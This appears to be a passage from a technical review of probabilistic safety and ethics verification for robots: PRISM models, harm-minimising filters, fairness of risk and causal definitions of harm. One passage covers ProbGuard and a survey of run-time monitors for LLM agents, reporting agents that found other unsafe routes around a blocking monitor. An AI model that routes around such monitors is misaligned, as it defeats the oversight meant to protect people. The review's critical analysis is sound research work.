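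Suppose experts put q between 0.3 and 0.7 and consider their opinion worth 10 to 20 observations. After 20 moves in 40 steps, the estimate of q lies between 0.43 and 0.57, and the probability of a fall with the early trigger lies between 0.19 and 0.32. If the data showed 38 moves instead, the estimate of q would lie between 0.73 and 0.90. That range is wider, despite the same amount of data, because the observed rate is outside the experts' range. Zhao and colleagues use such widening as a warning that conditions may have changed.

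Catastrophic failures need another method, because there are usually none in the data. Zhao and colleagues ask for a single opinion: how confident is the assessor that a catastrophic failure is impossible from a particular unsafe state? Call that confidence θ. Many different sets of beliefs are consistent with it. The method picks the one that gives the highest expected probability of failure after n steps from that state without a catastrophe. This expected probability is at most:

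(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(n + 1) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

With θ = 0.9 and 1,000 safe steps, the bound is about 0.00004. Ten times as many safe steps would cut it to about a tenth.

Conservative Bayesian inference is conservative only relative to the initial confidence, θ. With θ = 0.5, the bound after 1,000 safe steps is nine times as high as with θ = 0.9. An assessor who began by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible would get about 0.001, or 24 times the bound for θ = 0.9. The low bound therefore depends largely on the initial 90% confidence, which somebody has to justify.

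Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on a model of an underwater robot that searches for a panel, turns a valve and may run into muddy water. They simulated the missions in PRISM, with values informed by a real underwater project, although their abstract mentions data from a real deployment. Because they chose the true probabilities themselves, a reader can check the estimates against them.

After 49 missions, the estimated probability of completing the next one was between 0.857 and 0.961, and that of a catastrophic failure was between about 0.0008 and 0.0016. The estimate for the catastrophic transition was 0.000032, about three times the true value of 0.00001, so it erred on the safe side. One of the seven ranges for ordinary transitions, 0.0014 to 0.0032, missed the true value of 0.001. These ranges reflect disagreement between initial opinions and leave out some of the chance variation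 in the data, so they are not 95% confidence intervals, and a miss doesn't mean that the method has failed.

### Injuries near farm robots

Two studies of farm robots varied their inputs to see which matter most for people nearby. In *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024) modelled robots that carry trays for fruit pickers, pick fruit, or treat plants with ultraviolet light that can burn skin and eyes. The researchers chose all the probabilities themselves rather than estimating them from data.

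They raised one kind of failure at a time from 10% to 100%, with the rest of the safety system at its best, middling or worst settings. PRISM then calculated the highest probability of at least one injury during a complete task, such as treating five rows of plants. These are some of the results with the best settings:

| Input raised from 10% to 100% | Harm | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people misunderstand the warnings | Exposure to the light | 10.9% to 61.3% |
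| The robot fails to detect people in time | Exposure to the light | 17.8% to 20.8% |
| An untrained person turns up unexpectedly | Exposure to the light | 17.8% to 88.7% |
| The robot misreads a worker's hand signals | Collision while carrying trays | 14.4% to 78.9% |

In this model, keeping people away from the lamp matters far more than improving the detector. Training made little difference to some of the collision risks, because trained workers walk up to the robot to load trays.

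Guevara and colleagues report a 61.3% probability of injury when nobody understands the warnings, and the figure is the same for the best, middling and worst settings. It also equals the probability of meeting at least one person in nine independent chances of 10% each (1 − 0.9⁹). Practically every encounter therefore seems to count as an injury in this case, and the result mostly reflects the modellers' assumption about how many encounters could occur.

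The paper's conclusion gives a probability of around 41% that a robot with "robust" perception harms an untrained person. That matches a result in which detection fails only 10% of the time but the other inputs have their worst settings. When those inputs have their best settings, the probability is 17.8%.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* focuses on the robot's movement between rows. It models three kinds of people, who differ in how likely they are to enter each successive zone around the robot. Someone determined to reach the robot enters every zone with probability 1. The probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5 for a less aware but cautious person, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3 for an aware person. The detector is absent, ordinary or excellent. An ordinary detector notices a person with probability 0.4 beyond 7 metres and 0.7 between 3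 and 7 metres, while an excellent one does so with probability 0.99 in both zones.

An ordinary detector cut the probability of injury by a factor of about 10, and an excellent one by about 100. Greater awareness alone did not reduce the probability to an acceptable level. The model doesn't vary warnings separately, because the probabilities of approaching the robot already include their effect. The PRISM query gives the probability that the person is in danger at one particular step, not the probability of an injury at any time during the job.

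The two studies suggest very different benefits from a better detector, probably because they define harm differently. Guevara and colleagues count a person as harmed once she is within 7 metres of the working lamp, however briefly, so a detector that reacts at 7 metres may already be too late. In the light-treatment study, harm starts at 3 metres, which leaves the robot several metres in which to notice her and stop. Neither team compared its probabilities with incidents on real farms.

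### Comparing the model, simulation and trials

Webster and colleagues did make such a comparison for the handover, using an approach they call corroboration. Analysts estimate the same quantity with a formal model, a simulation and physical trials, and if the results differ, they look for the mistake in whichever of the three could have caused the difference. Webster and colleagues estimated the probability of a successful handover, which is easier to measure than harm.

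The robot releases the table leg only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. With sensors assumed to be 95% accurate, PRISM calculated a success rate of almost 100%. In simulation, only 80 of 100 handovers succeeded. The simulation showed that the robot could drop the leg before the handover, which the PRISM model had left out, but it greatly exaggerated how often this happened.

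In the trials with volunteers, 88 of 100 handovers succeeded. Two failed because of the robot's grip, seven because the robot did not register the person's pull, and three because it misjudged the position of the hand. Webster and colleagues then adjusted the simulator to produce similar failures, and 439 of 500 simulated handovers (87.8%) succeeded. One simulated run also exposed a software crash that the volunteers had not encountered.

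Better sensor figures alone did not repair the PRISM model:

| PRISM model | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Assumed sensor rates | 0.999995 |
| Measured sensor rates | 0.999995 |
| One reading per sensor in each handover | 0.900 |
| Grip failures added | 0.882 |
| Software crashes added | 0.880 |

The original model let the sensors retry until the robot gave up after 100 seconds, so a wrong reading hardly mattered. But the measured rates were failures per handover, not per reading. Someone who pulls too gently may keep doing so, and another reading then won't help. Treating repeated readings as independent is the same mistake as treating a steady walker's steps as separate coin tosses. More trials would have made the sensor rates more precise but wouldn't have corrected this mistake.

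The final agreement is less impressive than it looks. The last PRISM result is essentially the product of four success rates, 0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998. The first three come from the same volunteer trials that supplied the 88%, and the last comes from the simulator, so the model could hardly have produced a very different result. A real test would compare the model's result with a new set of trials that were not used to adjust it.

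Webster and colleagues also report an average of 87.9% across the three methods, plus or minus 0.1%. The 0.1% describes how closely the methods agree. With 88 successes in 100 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate is about 80 to 93%. Even this wider range is enough to show that the robot met a target of 60% and missed one of 95%, at least with these users.

The agreement on successful handovers is not evidence that the robot is safe. The robot must not release the object when the person isn't ready, and PRISM gave a probability of 1 that it would meet this requirement. But the person in the model is always ready, so the robot could not violate it. The volunteers were always ready too, so the physical trials did not test the requirement either.

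### What to report with a probability of harm

To be useful, a probability of harm needs a definition of the harm and the period it covers. A 1% probability of injury per task becomes a 63% probability of at least one injury over 100 independent tasks. If the model leaves some choices open, analysts should also state whether the probability is the lowest or highest possible, or the result of a particular policy.

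Analysts should give a source and a plausible range for each important input, and show how the result changes across that range. They should also state the assumptions that no range covers, such as whether one step is independent of the next. Where observed runs exist, analysts should report how many there are, compare predicted and observed failures by type as well as in total, and state whether they had already used those runs to set the inputs.

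For the early trigger in the two-square example, such a report might read:

If the person moves closer with probability 0.5 at each step, the probability that she ever falls is 0.25. Varying the step probability from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the probability of a fall from 0.09 to 0.49. We chose these step probabilities ourselves. We assume that her steps are independent and that the robot always notices her and always stops her if it arrives in time. If she instead walks steadily, she falls every time. We have not compared the model with any observed runs.

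## Filters that weigh likelihood when they decide

The 2015 filter treats every predicted outcome as certain and looks only one action ahead. Checking cannot remove these limits because they are part of the filter's design. Many other systems share these limits. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, write that most approaches to machine ethics either assume that actions have fixed results or maximise expected utility, and that most existing systems pick the action that looks best at the moment.

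### Looking past the next action

In the two-square example, a person two squares from the hole cannot fall on the next step, whatever the robot does. A filter that looks one step ahead therefore keeps all the robot's actions, so the robot carries on towards its goal and sets off only when she is one square from the hole. At q = 0.5, this late trigger gives a 0.75 probability of a fall, compared with 0.25 for the minimum-harm policy of setting off at once. The robot's jump to the far corner in the 2015 grid was the same kind of mistake.

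A filter can use that policy without taking over the whole robot. When PRISM computes the lowest probability of harm x(s) from every state, it also produces a value for each action:

r(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

The value r is the probability of harm if the robot takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter passes the actions with the lowest r to the controller, which can pick any of them at every step without raising the probability of harm above its minimum. Using r removes both limits because it weights each outcome by its probability and covers everything that follows.

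Such a filter can be too strict. If staying near a person always makes her slightly safer, the robot will never do anything else. Allowing a little extra risk at each step can prevent this, but the extra risks add up. Suppose the filter also keeps any action whose r is within 0.25 of the lowest. At the start, waiting one step has an r of 0.5 and the lowest is 0.25, so the filter allows waiting. When the person is one square from the hole, waiting has an r of 0.875 and the lowest is 0.75, so the filter still allows it. A controller that waits whenever the filter allows it will never set off, and the person will fall with probability 1.

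Putting the limit on the whole run avoids this. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a trend in robotics from checking finished designs towards generating policies from a specification, with a guarantee on the probability that the policy meets the specification. Multi-objective model checking can trade one goal against another, so a designer could ask for the quickest policy that keeps the probability of a fall at or below 0.3.

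Looking several actions ahead takes much more computation. The e-puck's engine could simulate about 30 actions in its half second. Looking two actions ahead would take 930 simulations and about 15 seconds, and looking three ahead would take nearly eight minutes, even with only one predicted outcome per action. An MDP avoids most of this work because many sequences of actions lead to the same state, and the model checker needs only one value for each state. But there can be a great many states. If the e-puck arena were divided into 5-centimetre squares, the positions of one robot and two people alone would give about 4 billion combinations.

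The designer can do this work in advance and store the results in a table, so the robot only has to look up its current state. The table then depends on a model fixed beforehand, including the probabilities of what people do.

### When to block a person who might stop

Even with the right probabilities, the designer still has to choose a decision rule. Suppose a person is walking towards the hole and will stop unaided with probability s. If the robot blocks her, it always arrives in time, and the contact scores 4. If it leaves her alone, she falls with probability 1 − s, and a fall scores 10. Here is what five rules would have the robot do:

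| Rule | Robot blocks her when | s = 0.55 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the fall as certain | always | block | block |
| Act on the likeliest outcome | s is below 0.5 | leave | leave |
| Minimise expected severity | s is below 0.6 | block | leave |
| Keep the probability of a fall at or below 0.1 | s is below 0.9 | block | block |
| Minimise the probability of any harm, including contact | never, if s is above 0 | leave | leave |

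The 2014 engine would follow the first rule, because its ballistic model predicts that she keeps walking. If s were 0.9, nine in ten of its interventions would be unnecessary.

A robot that acts on the most likely outcome considers probability but ignores how bad the other outcome would be. At s = 0.55, the robot leaves her alone because she will probably stop, and it would do so even if falling would certainly kill her.

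Expected severity takes both into account. Blocking always has a severity of 4 and leaving her has an average severity of 10(1 − s), so blocking is better when s is below 0.6. This makes the size of the scores matter as well as their order. With one person in danger, the 2015 filter used only the order, so scores of 4 and 5 would have led to the same choice as 4 and 10. Under expected severity, the cut-off is one minus the ratio of the lower score to the higher, so scores of 4 and 5 move it to 0.2, and scores of 4 and 100 move it to 0.96. A designer who chose 4 and 10 merely to rank the outcomes has also decided, perhaps without noticing, that two falls are as bad as five bumps. Kolker and colleagues object to expected utility because it implies equivalences like this. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries equal a death.

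A cap on the probability of a fall needs no ratio, but someone has to choose the cap. With a cap of c, the robot blocks her whenever s is below 1 − c. The designer also has to decide what the robot does when no action meets the cap, for example because it sometimes arrives too late. Kolker and colleagues point out this problem in an earlier framework, Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems, which maximises reward subject to a moral constraint that every policy might violate. The robot could then fall back on the action with the lowest probability of a fall.

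The last row of the table also uses a minimum-harm rule, and it never sends the robot to help. Blocking her makes contact certain, so if contact counts as harm in the same way as a fall, leaving her alone always has the lower probability of harm. A filter that minimises the probability of harm therefore needs a label that separates the harms worth preventing from the harms the robot may cause in preventing them.

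The rules also differ in how precisely the designer must know s. If the designer knows only that s lies between 0.5 and 0.7, a cap of 0.1 still means blocking her, but minimising expected severity gives no definite answer. All five rules decide only once. A policy that looks further ahead might avoid some needless contact by waiting until the last moment when she can still be rescued, to see whether she stops.

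Some proposals attach probabilities to the moral priorities themselves. Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, suggest choosing the action with the highest expected utility, averaged over the possible circumstances and over ethical principles such as minimising harm. Each principle has a "probability" of taking priority in a given circumstance. This "probability" is a judgement about how much the principle should matter, so one cannot check it by counting how often something occurs, as one can with the probability of a circumstance.

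### Judging a policy by hindsight

Kolker and colleagues want a rule that handles uncertainty without measuring every moral concern on one scale. They build on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was defensible, given what was known at the time.

In their example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it researches the drug and fails, it has no cause for regret, because it accepted a reasonable risk. It does have cause for regret if it makes the beauty product, because it gave up the chance to save lives. An earlier paper, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), applied the procedure to single decisions. In that paper, "regret" means that the decision-making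 was logically flawed in retrospect, not that the machine feels anything.

The 2025 version compares whole policies in an MDP with a time limit. Each possible history of a policy supplies an argument that the policy was right. An argument from policy A attacks an argument from policy B if two things hold under one of the moral theories: A's history turned out better than B's, and A was expected to do better from the start. Bad luck alone is therefore not enough for an attack. The "non-acceptability" of a policy π is:

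N(π) = Σ P(h) · (number of attacks on h)

where the sum covers every history h of the policy. The method picks the policy with the lowest value. Designers can also rank the theories, in which case a higher-ranked theory that favours a policy cancels attacks on it from lower-ranked ones.

This adds nothing to the choice if expected severity is the only theory. The policy with the lowest expected severity then has a non-acceptability of 0, because nobody could have expected another policy to do better. The choice can change for the person near the hole if the robot also has an absolute duty never to touch people, ranked equally with severity. If s is 0.2, leaving her alone has a non-acceptability of 0.8, because she falls in 80% of runs and that outcome receives one attack. Blocking her always breaks the duty, so both outcomes of leaving her alone attack it, which gives it a non-acceptability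 of 2. The robot therefore leaves her alone. If severity ranks above the duty, those two attacks disappear, and the robot blocks her.

Kolker and colleagues describe non-acceptability as the probability of reaching an outcome with negative retrospection, but a value of 2 cannot be a probability. The formula counts an outcome once for each argument that attacks it. The result would be a probability only if each outcome counted at most once.

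They tested the method on a single case, a dilemma from the ethics literature. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin. His next delivery is 200 minutes away, and in each 10-minute step without insulin he dies with probability 0.6. He can wait, or he can go to his neighbour Carla's house and take hers, with a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way. Without her insulin, Carla dies with probability 0.1 per step. Hal can also leave money, and a large sum has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost. These were the results:

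| Moral theories | Selected policy | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | take the insulin | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare ranked first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare ranked first | take the insulin | 0 |
| Both ranked equally, with an absolute ban on stealing | take the insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, with Carla's welfare ranked lower | take it and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |
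| Carla's welfare, with a limited budget | take the insulin | 0 |
| The same, with an absolute ban on stealing | take the insulin | 0 |

The choice changes with the ranking, as it should if the theories affect the decision. Kolker and colleagues attribute the 0.109 mainly to outcomes in which Hal takes the insulin and dies anyway. They say that compensation brings non-acceptability partly back down from 0.237. But their results list the compensation run as also ranking Carla's welfare below Hal's, so that ranking may have caused the drop instead.

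The selected policy in the last row has a non-acceptability of 0, with nothing attacking it, even though it breaks an absolute ban on stealing. In the two budget runs, each step cost 1, and Hal's average cost before getting insulin could be at most 18.5. Never taking the insulin would cost 20, so the budget had already excluded every policy that respected the ban. Non-acceptability compares a policy only with the alternatives that remain, so removing better ones can lower its value without making anybody safer.

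Each run took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, for a model with only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the method's running time and memory use to grow exponentially, because it compares a policy's histories with one another and a policy can have exponentially many. They recommend it for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. A robot that has to decide every half second would need a faster method.

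### Learning the risk from past runs

All the methods so far need somebody to write the model. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns it from recordings instead. It monitors agents driven by large language models (LLMs), the kind of software behind chatbots, and can monitor other machines too. The figures below come from a version revised for a conference in October 2026.

To set up ProbGuard, an expert lists the true-or-false facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs and turns the counts into a Markov chain. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, so that step has a probability of about 0.17. During operation,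 PRISM calculates the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If this falls below a threshold θ (equivalently, if the probability of harm rises above 1 − θ), the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

Wang and colleagues tested household agents in a simulator, with 30 recorded runs per task:

| Monitoring | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
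|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent early prevents most of the unsafe behaviour, but it also keeps the agent from doing most of its work. A warning at the same threshold cuts unsafe runs by about 65% and preserves about 80% of the completed tasks, so it is probably the better choice unless the possible harm is severe.

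The second set of tests used Apollo, a self-driving system, in simulation. ProbGuard gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With θ at 0.3, it raised no false alarms on separate safe runs, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though a warning of 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. Wang and colleagues also report a warning 38.66 seconds ahead with θ at 0.7, but at that setting the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run too, so the early warning doesn't show that it could tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

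Calculating the risk afresh took the household agents 430 milliseconds per decision. Storing the probability for each state in advance and looking it up cut this to less than 50 milliseconds for models of up to 32 states.

The method has a statistical guarantee that, given enough recorded runs, the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one with 95% confidence. This requires between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving. For the household tasks, where Wang and colleagues use a stronger form of the guarantee, it requires between 530 and about 100,000. They had 30 runs, so the guarantee does not cover the models in their experiments. They acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful with realistic amounts of data.

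More runs would not correct a badly chosen set of facts, and the guarantee does not cover that error. In the stove example, the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for ten minutes while the stove is on. The model records whether the ten minutes are up, but not how many have passed. It therefore treats an agent that left one minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago as being in the same state, and calculates the same risk for both.

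Sparse recordings may omit a dangerous step, which would then get a probability of zero. To avoid this, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every possible step for household agents. If the agent visited a state ten times and four next states are possible, an unrecorded step gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. That may be a sensible precaution, but with so few runs, much of the estimated risk can come from the added counts.

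The recordings also show how the agent behaves without warnings, so once a warning changes its behaviour, the learned probabilities no longer describe what it will do next. Because the model is a Markov chain, its probabilities already include the agent's choices. ProbGuard can therefore report that the present course is risky but, unlike a minimum-harm filter, can't calculate which action would reduce the risk most.

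Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of LLM agents in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They find that run-time monitoring is the most mature way to enforce safety, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short periods. In one study they describe, a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating.

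### Rules without probabilities and scores that look like them

A system can also enforce ethical rules during operation without estimating how likely any outcome is. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* does this with SLEEC rules, which engineers can check for conflicts before deployment. In its example, a robot that helps people with diabetes through rehabilitation reminds the patient to eat at mealtimes. If the patient is asleep, the robot wakes them gently, unless they are in the dreaming phase of sleep. In that case, it lets them sleep and tells a nurse. If they are at risk of dangerously low blood sugar, it alerts the nurse.

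Each condition is either true or false. Someone has to decide what reading counts as "at risk", and beyond that point the robot responds the same way to a slight risk and a grave one. This makes its behaviour easy to predict and explain. On average, the robot received its instruction 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and evaluating the nine rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that time.

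The system chose the response that the rules prescribed in all 750 tests. The tests used random conditions and took their expected answers from the rules, so they show that the software follows the rules. They don't show whether patients would be better off, and the four experts who reviewed the rules could give only their judgement on that.

A rule could still use probabilities in its condition. The rule language allows comparisons with numbers, so a designer could write a rule that begins "if the probability of a fall is above 0.1" and have a model checker calculate that probability. Ethicists and lawyers could then see the threshold and debate it.

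The number has to be the probability of an event, though, and not everything with "risk" in its name is one. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable actions. Their governor passes it a description of a robot arm's task and calculates an "ethical risk":

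R = 0.6 × p(unsafe) + 0.2 × (1 − highest class probability) + 0.2 × variance of the class probabilities

If R reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The term p(unsafe) is the model's confidence that the description belongs in the "unsafe" class, not the probability that somebody gets hurt, and the other two terms make R even less like a probability. With two classes, R is only 0.65 or 0.70 when the model is completely confident that a task is unsafe, and 0.05 or 0.10 when it is completely confident that the task is safe, depending on which formula for variance the program uses. When the model is less confident, the uncertainty term rises and the variance term falls, so they partly cancel out.

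The classifier was correct about 73% of the time. It missed 419 of the 1,285 descriptions in the unsafe class, about a third. Its error on new examples rose during training while its error on the training examples fell, a sign that it was memorising them. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut acknowledge both problems. They tested the governor only on simulated tasks.

Even a perfect classifier would not give the probability of harm in a concrete scenario, because the governor reads the task description and does not track where people are. "Move the knife to the table" gets the same score whether the room is empty or somebody is reaching across the table.

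## What a probability of harm says about ethics

Even a genuine probability of harm does not by itself show that a robot behaves ethically. Suppose a manufacturer finds that a person falls with probability 0.01 in its model and concludes that its robot is ethical. The manufacturer is assuming that the model labels every harm that matters, that the robot's rules prioritize the right people, that the scenario is a fair test, and that whether an action is right depends only on its outcomes.

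### From a number to a verdict

A model that labels only falls and collisions as harm counts every run without them as safe. Sharkey (2017) points out in *Can we program or train robots to be good?* that Asimov's laws seem aimed at short-term physical safety, whereas a robot can also cause psychological trauma or physical harm that appears much later. The model would count a run as safe even if the robot frightened somebody so badly that she stopped going out alone.

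Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of actors also comes from outside the model. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) say that regulators, designers and users might each set some of the priorities. They note that the British standard BS 8611 sets out the ethical issues without prescribing answers.

The choice of scenario can change the verdict on the same robot. In the two-square example with q = 0.5, the early trigger gives a 0.25 probability of a fall if the person starts two squares from the hole, but 0.75 if she starts one square away. A manufacturer who tests only the safer starting position can truthfully report 0.25. If one person in ten starts one square away and the rest start two squares away, the average probability of a fall is 0.30.

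The assumption that outcomes determine whether an action is right is itself a moral theory. Charisi and colleagues argue that whoever tells a system that learns ethics from data to look at consequences and ignore motives has largely chosen its moral theory. Someone who uses PRISM to check only for falls has made the same choice. A robot that blocks a person to save her and one that happens to cross her path on its way to a charger may have the same probability of harm, and telling them apart would require checking their reasons.

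### Who bears the risk

Adding up falls hides who falls. In the published grid, all the risk is on person 2. The other two designs below are invented, but they have the same average number of falls:

| Design | Person 1 falls | Person 2 falls | Average falls per run | At least one person falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published grid | 0 | 0.719 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| Equal risk, never both | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
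| Equal risk, both or neither | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.719 | 0.359 |

An analyst who looks only at the average would treat all three designs alike, but one who wants to minimize the chance that anybody falls would prefer the design in which both people fall together.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a policy that certainly harms one person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The expected harm is equal, but people find it particularly troubling when the risk is concentrated on one person. One remedy, which the paper takes from Heidari and colleagues, is to adjust each probability with a weighting function before adding them up.

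Weighting probabilities can make a shared risk look more or less serious. Suppose 100 people each face a 1% risk. A function that maps 1% to 2% gives a total of 2, so the shared risk looks worse than one certain victim. A function that maps 1% to 0 makes the shared risk look harmless. Beckers and colleagues report that people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them, but this is evidence about psychology and doesn't settle which policy is fair.

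They also propose a penalty. The modeller lists the groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately, which can be as small as one person. If any group's average harm exceeds the overall average by β, an amount α is added to the total. If each fall in the grid counts as one unit of harm, the overall average is 0.359 per person and person 2's is 0.719, so with β = 0.2 the grid incurs the penalty and the equal-risk designs do not.

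However, a large penalty can give a better score to a robot that protects people less. With α = 1, the grid scores 1.719, while a robot that let person 1 fall as often as person 2 would score only 1.438. The formula would therefore rank that robot above the grid, although it protects person 1 less and person 2 no better.

A cap for each person avoids this problem, and PRISM can check it directly:

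```
P<=0.4 [ F "fall1" ] & P<=0.4 [ F "fall2" ]
```

The grid fails this test, as does a robot that lets both people fall with probability 0.719, while both equal-risk designs pass. So fairness can be checked as a further property, once somebody has justified the cap and decided whom to compare. Deciding whom to compare is harder than it looks, because "person 2" is a starting square rather than a particular person. If people take that square at random, the risk evens out over many days, but if a cleaner usually works there, the same cleaner bears the risk every day.

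### The same scenario without the filter

A run counts as harmful whether the robot pushed the person, ignored her or had no way to reach her. To find out what the filter contributes, analysts need to check the same scenario with only the filter switched off. In the two-square example, everybody falls without the filter, so the late trigger's 0.75 probability of harm is an improvement. If some people turned back on their own, so that only 60% fell without the filter, the same 0.75 would mean that the filter made harm more likely.

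Removing the robot altogether tests a different decision, whether to deploy it, since people may walk differently when a robot is in their way.

Both comparisons use only the total probability of harm, which doesn't distinguish harm the robot causes from harm it fails to prevent. Beckers and colleagues discuss a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die of the disease. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 20% of patients dead, yet doctors systematically favour the first treatment, which never kills anyone itself. Similarly, a robot that fails to reach one person in five and a robot that knocks one person in five into the hole have the same probability of harm.

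PRISM can distinguish the two robots if the model gives falls after a push their own label. The number of individuals an intervention made worse off is harder to determine. Death rates of 50% without the lethal treatment and 20% with it are compatible with the treatment having killed anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients who would otherwise have survived, because no patient can be observed both treated and untreated. If the patients it kills are a random sample, the figure is 10%, since half of them would have survived untreated. The same uncertainty applies to people near the hole.

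### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines an action as harming a person if it leaves her below a default level of wellbeing, and if choosing it over some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. Failing to act can also be a cause, so a robot can cause a fall by standing still.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he might have been. Beckers and colleagues find it natural to say that the customer harmed him in the United States, where his income depends on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. For a robot, the default might depend on what people can reasonably expect. A robot that an employer installed to guard the hole would harm the staff by standing still, but one could argue that a delivery robot that happened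 to be passing only failed to help.

Blocking somebody is a harder case. The paper's closest example is a driverless car that will hit a stationary car ahead within 8 seconds. The system gives its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him mildly. By the paper's definition, the car harms Bob, because he would have been unhurt if it had hit neither the fence nor the other car. But it does not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more.

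Bob disagrees. He says he would have found a way round if the car had alerted him. If the car could have alerted him, and he is right about his driving, it did strictly harm him. Similarly, a robot that bumps into a person to save her may strictly harm her if it could have shouted a warning instead. A filter without shouting on its list of actions would not account for that option.

*Quantifying Harm* defines the amount of harm as the gap between the actual outcome and a better one that the alternative would have caused, ignoring any part of the gap above the default. With the 2014 severity scores and "unhurt" as the default, blocking the person causes 4 points of harm. Leaving her to fall causes 6 points, the difference between a fall (10) and a bump (4).

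Now suppose the bump scored 7. Blocking would cause 7 points of harm and leaving her would cause only 3, so a robot that minimised harm in this sense would let her fall, although falling is the worse outcome. Counting only strict harm avoids this, because blocking then scores 0. Beckers and colleagues mention that version but set it aside for simplicity.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, consider the definition too permissive because, in their view, causing a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. They compare the action with a default action, so if the default is to do nothing, blocking the person does her no harm. Beckers and colleagues object that this comparison implies that nobody who takes the default action can cause harm. If the default is to withhold treatment, a doctor who never treats anyone causes no harm. By the same reasoning, a robot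 that never moved would cause no harm, however many people fell.

### Estimating intention from behaviour

A robot can cause a fall without intending one. In an agent program with explicit goals, an investigator can read the intention from the code, but many machine-learned systems have no such code. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of intention in behaviour instead.

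They model the situation as an MDP and compute the lowest and highest probability, P_min and P_max, that any reasonable policy could give to the event in question. They also compute P_π, its probability under the agent's actual policy. For each state s:

agency: σ(s) = P_max − P_min

intention quotient: ρ(s) = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

The quotient is 0 if the agent does all it can to avoid the event and 1 if it does all it can to bring it about. If agency is low, the agent could hardly affect the outcome, so its behaviour is weak evidence either way. For a whole run, agency is the average over all states, and the quotient is an average that gives more weight to states with high agency.

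Their example is a car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing on a slippery road, where a parked truck had blocked the view. They required an average agency of at least 0.5 for any verdict. Above that threshold, a quotient of at least 0.75 counted as evidence of intention, and a quotient of at most 0.25 counted as evidence against it. The collision itself had an agency of 0.18 and a quotient of 0.73, so it was inconclusive.

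They then generated similar collisions with a different road surface, a more or less cautious pedestrian, or no truck. Over 21 runs in total, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the agency 0.50, high enough to count under the method as evidence that the car acted to hit the pedestrian. A second driving policy had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 runs, which is evidence against intention. A third policy's quotient was still near 0.53 after 100 runs, which was inconclusive.

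The two-square example shows a weakness in the method. If the robot never intervenes, the probability of a fall is 1, the highest possible, whereas the best policy would have made it 0.25. At the start, the quotient is therefore 1 and the agency 0.75, both above the thresholds for the car. The method would find evidence that the robot intended the fall, although the robot may just have no program for noticing people. The robot with the late trigger has an inconclusive quotient of 0.67, and it acts late because it looks only one step ahead.

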